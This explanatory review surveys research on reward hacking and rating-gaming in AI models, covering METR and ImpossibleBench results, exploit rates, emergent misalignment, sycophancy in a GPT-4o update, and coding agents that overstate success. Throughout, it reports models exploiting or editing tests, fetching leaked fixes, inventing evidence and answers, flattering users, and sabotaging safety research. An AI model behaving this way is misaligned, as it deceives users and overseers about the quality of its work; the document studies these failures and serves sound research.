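Rates of reward hacking vary widely between tasks. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies roughly 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. This may be because RE-Bench lets the model read the entire scoring program, but the tasks may also be harder. These figures are probably too low, because when METR compared its two detection methods on another model's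 runs, each missed hacks that the other had caught. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who attempted its tasks, although they earned more for higher scores.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one optimisation task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often o3's first response planned a hack. It did so in 16 runs with the original prompt, and in 16 with "Please do not cheat" added. The count was 14 with "Please do not reward hack", and also 14 when the prompt asked o3 to avoid shortcuts because researchers would use the code in work on Alzheimer's disease. When the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended, the count was 19. With only 20 runs per prompt, differences of two or three could easily be chance, but o3 planned a hack in most runs with every one of these prompts.

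Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that wording could matter much more. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, and told models to follow the written task. A solution that does so cannot pass, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. On one set of short programming problems, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Even the loosest prompt forbade changing the tests, but the strictest also told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, an alternative that METR's added sentences did not include.

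Prompts worked less well on larger tasks. When SWE-bench problems came with contradictory tests, stricter wording reduced the rate at which GPT-5 gamed the tests only from 66% to 54%. Giving models a formal way to stop and call for a human lowered GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Some models game checks even without the unusual pressure of an impossible task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with honest solutions, such as searching server logs or repairing damaged data. Each model attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of up to seven linked tasks. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. With samples of this size, an observed 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. In one run, o3 found a file of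 precomputed answers and finished in two steps instead of about eight. Rates rose sharply in chains of five tasks. The fifth task was the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself, which may have made an honest attempt less attractive.

Reward hacking also occurs outside coding tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer-service model can raise its average rating by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every model they tested gamed most of the eight settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

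Newer models still game automated checks. Rogero cites METR's risk report for February and March 2026, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. Rogero doesn't say how many attempts there were.

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it published no percentage. METR was estimating the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. When METR discarded the cheating runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust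 measurement. In its system card, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

### Do more capable models game checks more often?

Published studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Cursor found a similar trend, except in GPT models, according to Rogero. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. Every model they tested could pass nearly all the visible tests in SpecBench, but the stronger models did much better on the hidden tests.

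Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counts as a hack. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. A weak model that writes a database whose parts don't work together therefore gets a large hacking score, even if it wasn't trying to cheat. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. Their result mostly shows that more capable models write better programs, and it provides little evidence about models' willingness to cheat.

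ImpossibleBench has the reverse bias. It counts only successful cheating, and some exploits take skill, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails appears not to have cheated.

Task difficulty matters too. Suppose a model looks for a shortcut only when it can't solve a task honestly. A stronger model gets stuck less often, but is better at finding a shortcut when it does. The following figures are invented to show the effect:

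| Model and tasks | Gets stuck | Finds a working shortcut when stuck | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, ordinary tasks | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Stronger model, ordinary tasks | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Weaker model, impossible tasks | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Stronger model, impossible tasks | 100% | 40% | 40% |

The stronger model hacks slightly less on ordinary tasks and four times as much on impossible ones, although neither model has changed its behaviour. Real models seem to follow a similar pattern. Thaman made harder versions of the same tasks, which lengthened the typical honest solution from 12 steps to 23 without adding new ways to cheat. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable alone, but chance is unlikely to explain increases in all 13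 models.

Capability alone can't explain how often models game checks. In Thaman's standard tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had similar success rates (88.5% and 87.9%), but Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 0% and o3 had one of 11.8%. Differences in how their developers trained them probably explain the gap.

Studies also differ on whether failed attempts count as cheating. Gui counted searches for answers that weren't there, and so did METR in some of its 2025 runs. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether a score is valid. To find out whether models are becoming more willing to cheat knowingly, researchers need a narrower definition and a comparison on tasks that are equally hard for each model, and none of these benchmarks has both.

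### Does training teach the habit?

Comparisons between related models suggest that reinforcement learning makes hacking more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first with additional training, mostly reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model's hacking rate was between 32% and 170% higher, in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which would make sense if the models learned to hack on coding problems. But some of the earlier models were too weak to make progress in the more complicated settings, so part of the increase may reflect the later models' greater ability.

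Thaman found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. Because all of their later training differed, this is strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits, but weaker evidence that it causes them.

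Before training its Qwen3-Coder-Next model, the Qwen team removed the usual sources of leaked fixes from its bug-fixing environments, including links to the online copy of each project. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents found new ways to get the existing fixes as they became more capable during training, such as by reconnecting to the online copy or downloading the project again. The team couldn't cut off the network, because agents need it for legitimate work such as installing software. Instead, it blocked commands that combined a repository link with a network-access tool, and told the agent why. Manual inspection then showed that the hacking had effectively stopped. The team later added a monitor of agents' behaviour, although METR warns that penalising only the hacks a monitor detects may teach models to hide them.

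Such attempts are hard to count. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also describes a model looking up later fixes during training, and measures this by counting keywords in the model's commands. One of those keywords appears in a routine command for listing a project's history, which Gui treats as ordinary engineering, so the count may include legitimate work.

Two experiments found much less learning. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main analyses, fixing them before collecting the data. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. One was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 generated tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the version with more tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems, and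 the data made a gap of more than 0.75 points unlikely.

Zhang examined all 2,821 answers that were rewarded under the original tests but failed the larger set, and about 48% had verified bugs. But such answers became no more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Models from two other families gave similar results, and in one of them the share of such answers fell.

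Training does not necessarily amplify every false positive. A buggy answer that passes the check earns the same reward as a correct one, so if the model can often solve the problem correctly, training is unlikely to favour the bug. Zhang tested small models on short problems and makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

In the second experiment, *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and trained Qwen 3 models on them. The models learned hacking very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many apparent hacks were honest but buggy answers that passed weak tests.

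These results fit the others if the main obstacle to hacking is finding an exploit. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time, and a small model may almost never find an exploit by chance. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, removed this obstacle by giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hints about two exploits and training it on problems with incorrect tests. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was doing so almost every time by the end of 24 training steps.

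Besides particular exploits, a model could learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from o3's reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint on two sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

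An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style. Across 14 evaluations, later checkpoints favoured the grader's preference more strongly on average, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just to any document. The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so these percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

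### Can hacking spread to other behaviour?

Højmark and colleagues found a related effect in gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. Training it to hack tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. Learning to hack may therefore change how a model behaves in other situations.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more serious version of this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to cheat the reward, then trained it on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and Jose and Stastny write that it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. Rogero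 adds that later training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. One interpretation is that the training changes the character the model adopts. A model that repeatedly earns rewards for cheating may come to act like the sort of assistant that cheats, and such an assistant might also lie or sabotage.

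The most successful remedy in Anthropic's experiment was *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but the other misbehaviour largely disappears. If the character-based explanation is right, this works because hacking with permission doesn't imply dishonesty. That explanation would also explain the finding in The Decoder's headline, since a model that hacks after a strict prohibition is disobeying its instructions. Still, as Rogero notes, nobody understands very well why inoculation works.

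Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, while models that learned to hack with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never hacked. They also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but the documents did not reduce its misalignment after it learned to hack. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hackers trained without the documents.

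Inoculation prompting has not always worked. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. In a separate study, Anthropic warns that choosing an effective prompt in advance can be hard and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

The misbehaviour may also persist but be hidden. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples with inoculation prompts, and the models then behaved well on standard tests. Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt brought the misbehaviour back, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, which is closer to how developers use the method. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026)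 supports the idea that the misbehaviour is tied to a context. Prompts that brought it back more strongly also put the model into an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produces.

Mixing bad examples with good ones has the same weakness, and most real training data is a mixture. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in a coding task.

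## How do AI systems game human ratings?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot trained in 2017 to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of its behaviour as the reward. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators watched from a single angle and couldn't see the gap. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual guide.

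*When Your AIs Deceive You* describes the general condition for this kind of failure. RLHF can give an AI an incentive to do something bad that looks better to its evaluators than it is. The robot's evaluators lacked a second camera angle, whereas people who rate written answers more often lack time or expertise, so they reward *apparent quality*, meaning how good an answer looks in the time available. Training favours whatever raises apparent quality most easily, even if real quality stays the same.

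Some simple arithmetic shows when this is likely. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. Then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the chance that a rater approves a correct answer, and f is the chance that a rater approves a wrong one (the false positive rate). With invented values of 50% for c, 70% for t and 40% for f, raters approve 55% of answers. A model could raise this to 65% by becoming more accurate, but c would have to climb from 50% to 83%. It could get the same approval by making its wrong answers more convincing, so that f rises from 40% to 60%.

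If a model is correct a fraction c of the time, and raters approve a fraction t of its correct answers and f of its wrong ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by t − f points, and each extra point of f raises it by 1 − c points. Improving accuracy therefore raises approval little when raters struggle to tell right from wrong, and persuading raters to accept wrong answers raises it most when the model is often wrong. Both conditions tend to hold on difficult tasks.

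### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters often prefer longer answers, probably because length looks like thoroughness. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model with RLHF on the human ratings collected for WebGPT, and its average answer grew from about 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. The extra length accounted for about 98% of the improvement in its reward score. Longer answers can be better, but a model that improves its reward almost entirely through length has learned little else about quality.

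A confident tone can also raise ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, wordy or flattering. A rater who can't check a claim relies mostly on how the model presents it, so an honest "I'm not sure" may look like a worse answer.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lambert's *Over Optimization* attributes it partly to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive or confident relative to being accurate. It is especially hard to avoid when the user is also the rater. Someone who asks a chatbot to assess their business plan and then rates the assessment has a personal interest in a favourable verdict.

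### What RLHF did to evaluators' accuracy

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would teach models to mislead the people checking their work. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python solution to an algorithmic problem. The solution counted as correct only if it passed every official test, an average of 34 per problem.

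The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of them knew whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team imitated them by rewarding the language model for passing the two easiest official tests.

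Correctness barely improved in any of the three training runs, but the evaluators' verdicts changed a great deal:

| Task and reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

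An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two possible answers is worse than chance. The students put at least as much effort into evaluating programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

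The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but looked worse, because its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

To check the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards had taught the models to mislead. The team also tried to detect bad answers with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but on the RLHF-trained model, the probe did little better than chance.

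The reading task favoured persuasion to an unusual degree. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The model also seems to have trained without the passages, since the only listed training inputs are the question and the answer options. It could still learn to pick more plausible options, as the run with the true reward showed, but it had no way to find real evidence. A model that can read its sources might gain more from answering correctly.

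The programming result is limited in a different way because its reward came from tests, so it shows that a model trained on weak tests can also fool people who write weak tests. The experiment is good evidence that approval and correctness can diverge under ordinary training. But all of its models had only 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current systems, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to today's chatbots.

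### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert quotes an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea.

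The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company described no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

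The new model had generally done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, which tracked ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that could have shown whether the model was sycophantic. It released the update because users seemed to like it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

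By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

The users in the A/B test were reacting to answers addressed to them, while the expert testers were comparing the model's general manner with OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which they knew well. The testers' judgement was better, but it was too vague to outweigh the favourable numbers.

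OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it may do less for users who never find out that the advice was bad. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests before launches and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if the A/B results were good.

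### Goblins

Evaluators who judge one answer at a time can also miss repetition across answers, such as the opening line that nearly all of one model's stories shared in the experiment by Raychev and colleagues. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, usually in metaphors. A single use could be charming, but later models used the words even more.

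OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The company then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. The reward's designers wanted playfulness, and mentioning a goblin was an easy way to seem playful.

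The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped spread the habit. Some of the rewarded outputs became examples in later training data, which made the model more likely to use the words again.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it also mentioned goblins too often, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions. OpenAI did not specify in its account whether the reward was learned from human ratings. Human raters or LLM judges could cause the same problem, since neither can tell from one answer that the model has made the same joke thousands of times.

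### Coding agents that overstate their success

People who use coding agents often rely on the agent's own summary, because reading all the code takes too long. An agent can therefore make its work look better by describing it more favourably. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the AI research organisation Transluce in August 2026, examines this behaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. It defines *overselling* as giving a reasonable user the impression that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports, when the agent had access to accurate information.

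Most of the sessions studied in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* came from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from developers who agreed to share them. An LLM judge assessed 4,788 SWE-chat sessions for overselling and found it in 34.7% of them, with severe overselling in 1.8%. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up the answers, saved them as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The confused user asked where the answers had come from. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although it had no way to see the page.

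The 34.7% figure includes many mild cases, and a single misleading claim was enough to count, even if the agent later corrected it. The figures for severe overselling are probably more reliable, because Transluce had a second model argue against those verdicts while developing the test. The large gap between the two groups of sessions suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and what they ask it to do.

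*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) counted only problems that developers objected to. It found 16,118 of them in 20,574 sessions, some of which also came from SWE-chat. In 22.58% of these problems, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too soon. Problems became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and answers that sound complete, because honesty is harder to measure. The trend is uncertain, since it wasn't statistically significant when they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately.

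An agent's confidence may be almost useless for judging whether it succeeded. Turing, an AI training-data company, found that agents claimed success in 84.3% of failed attempts at a benchmark and 80.6% of successful ones. They expressed doubt or pointed out a gap in only 3.7% of the failures, compared with 7.1% of the successes.

None of this proves that training on human ratings causes overselling. Agents also train on programmatic checks, many of which ignore the summary, so the reward doesn't discourage an inaccurate one. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who often saw agents oversell their work thought the problem was more common on very difficult or hard-to-check tasks. That fits the earlier arithmetic, but agents also make more honest mistakes on such tasks.

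### Are users the most faithful verifiers?

Despite these problems, the Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that users are the most faithful verifiers. They know what they wanted, and they care whether the result is useful. Someone who uses a program all week may notice faults that a paid rater would miss in a ten-minute review.

The team collected 125,528 records of senior software engineers at its company working with a coding assistant. An LLM judge read each of the engineers' replies and decided what it implied about the assistant's previous work. "No, revert it" is clearly negative, while accepting a change and moving straight to a new request can signal approval. This produced 535,737 annotated rounds. Excluding the rounds in which engineers first described their task, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

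Engineers rarely praised good work, but their complaints were usually easy to recognise. The judge was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative labels, compared with 18.7% of the neutral ones. Most complaints were about substance, with faulty execution accounting for 56.6% and misunderstandings for another 21.1%.

The most successful method of training on this feedback made work that engineers had approved more likely and work they had rejected less likely. Compared with imitating all of the recorded work, it raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal company benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. An LLM judge also rated the model's communication 26.5% higher on tasks it failed, which is some evidence that the model hadn't just learned to hide its failures.

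These results are compatible with what happened to GPT-4o. Senior engineers can run the code and see whether it works, while many ChatGPT users ask for advice that they can't quickly check. The Qwen team also trained on a fixed set of past conversations. It chose not to turn the feedback into a reward model because it expected a stronger policy to exploit one. OpenAI used users' thumbs ratings as a reward during reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o could keep producing new answers and learn which kinds users liked.

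The neutral replies are the main weakness of the Qwen team's approach. A user who believes a false report of success moves on to the next request, just as a satisfied user would. Suppose an agent fails 100 times and the user notices 60 of the failures. The feedback discourages those 60 but not the other 40. If developers repeat this training many times, a growing share of the remaining failures will be ones that users don't notice.

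Agents don't reliably point out such failures themselves. In 91.49% of the cases where Tang and colleagues could see how a problem was resolved, the agent fixed it after the developer objected. The agent corrected itself in only 2.99%. These figures somewhat understate how often agents correct themselves, because the study looked only for problems that developers had objected to. Even so, complaints from users seem to be much better evidence of how well an agent did than a lack of complaints.

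### Can raters get better at this?

The white lines in the robot experiment gave evaluators the information they lacked. For written answers and code, researchers usually propose giving raters more time, choosing more expert raters, or having another AI help them.

More time clearly makes some judgements possible. The correct answers in the reading task that Wen and colleagues used came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. But careful ratings don't guarantee a good reward model. One of the two reward models for that task learned from people who also had no time limit, and training against it still raised the false positive rate by 24 points. That reward model's listed inputs didn't include the passage, so it probably couldn't have checked quotations against the text, however careful the raters were.

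Expertise helped OpenAI's testers notice that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but it offers limited protection under time pressure. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues had experience in Python but still accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. The study didn't compare evaluators with different skills or time limits, so it can't show how much more skill or time would help. The evaluators also judged only whether each output was right or wrong, and more detailed feedback might be harder to game.

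Another AI can help human raters by criticising an answer, writing tests, dividing a task into smaller parts or arguing the other side in a debate. Results have been mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading questions, while Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critics helped catch bugs in code written by language models.

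Wen and colleagues point out that most of the studies they reviewed didn't test these aids on subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues (2022) did. This gap matters because an aid that catches only careless mistakes could make raters more confident in answers that are wrong in less obvious ways.

AI critics can also learn to game ratings. If a critic is rewarded for persuading people that it has found a flaw, it may learn to describe convincing flaws that don't exist. Its help is safer when the rater can check it directly, for example by running a test case to see whether the program fails.

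## How often would people reject work that passes automated tests?

Experts can find problems in work that has passed its tests, and their objections help identify what the tests miss. In the March 2026 METR study introduced earlier, project maintainers reviewed bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and, on average, rejected more than half of the AI-written patches that had passed. Some rejections reflected the maintainers' own inconsistency, but after correcting for that, METR still estimated that roughly half of the patches were not good enough to merge.

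Two of the four maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The others work on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. The four reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 of the original human fixes. The AI-written patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

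Hiding who wrote each patch matters because reviewers may be harder on code they know an AI wrote. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for an explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version and 21 were more willing. METR's blinding was imperfect, since a maintainer might recognise an AI's style or remember an old fix.

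### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so they would presumably also reject some AI patches that were just as good. If they had rejected 32% of the AI patches that passed the tests, the same rate as for human fixes, that would not have been evidence against the tests.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of tasks, and maintainers accept its patches on 34%. The raw gap is 36 percentage points. Dividing 34% by 68% gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%, which reduces the gap to 20 points. The test score needs no adjustment because every human fix passes the tests.

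Across the five models, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, so reviewer inconsistency accounts for just under a third of the raw gap. The remaining gap is still large, given that the models passed the tests on only about 56% of tasks on average. The gap also affects estimates of the length of tasks the models can handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval.

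The correction is rough. The baseline comes from only 47 human fixes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. Reviewers do sometimes accept weak evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow software and found that, in most of the merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code.

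METR also assumed maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. When maintainers checked 31 such patches, covering 27 tasks, they found valid work on only one task. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) found more of these false negatives when it loosened overly specific tests on suspect tasks and many previously failing patches passed. If METR missed many valid patches, its 24.2-point gap is too large, but this would not change how often maintainers rejected patches that had passed.

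The maintainers' objections went beyond final details. They also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and judged about 85% of the human fixes to be at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch that met this lower bar, instead of only those the maintainers accepted, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

### Why reviewers rejected the patches

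The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the bug properly. Claude Opus 4 had more patches whose only problem was code quality, such as wordy code or ignored project conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

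A smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, gives a more detailed breakdown. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. The staff recorded every type of problem they found:

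| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code-quality problems | 64% | 50% |

One of the four passing patches added a function that cuts a section out of text while treating each emoji as a single character. It passed 26 thorough test cases and did the same thing as the human version. But the agent had rewritten a function the project already had, added unnecessary checks, and had not written adequate tests or documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the patch mergeable. The average for the four passing patches was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers typically took for a whole task.

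Four patches are too few to support a general rejection rate. The METR staff who reviewed them were not maintainers, were not blinded, and had no human baseline. They also applied a stricter standard than the later study, in which METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, which was enough to reject them. The useful part of the study is its list of faults, most of which the project's tests could not have detected.

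### Omission and gaming

A bad patch can score well through *omission*, when the tests don't measure what is wrong with it. In the emoji example, no unit test checked whether the documentation was complete. A bad patch can also score well through *gaming*, when the system exploits the test, as with the stored compiler outputs described earlier. Developers need to measure the missing property to fix an omission, whereas to stop gaming they need to close off the exploit, and the system may then find another.

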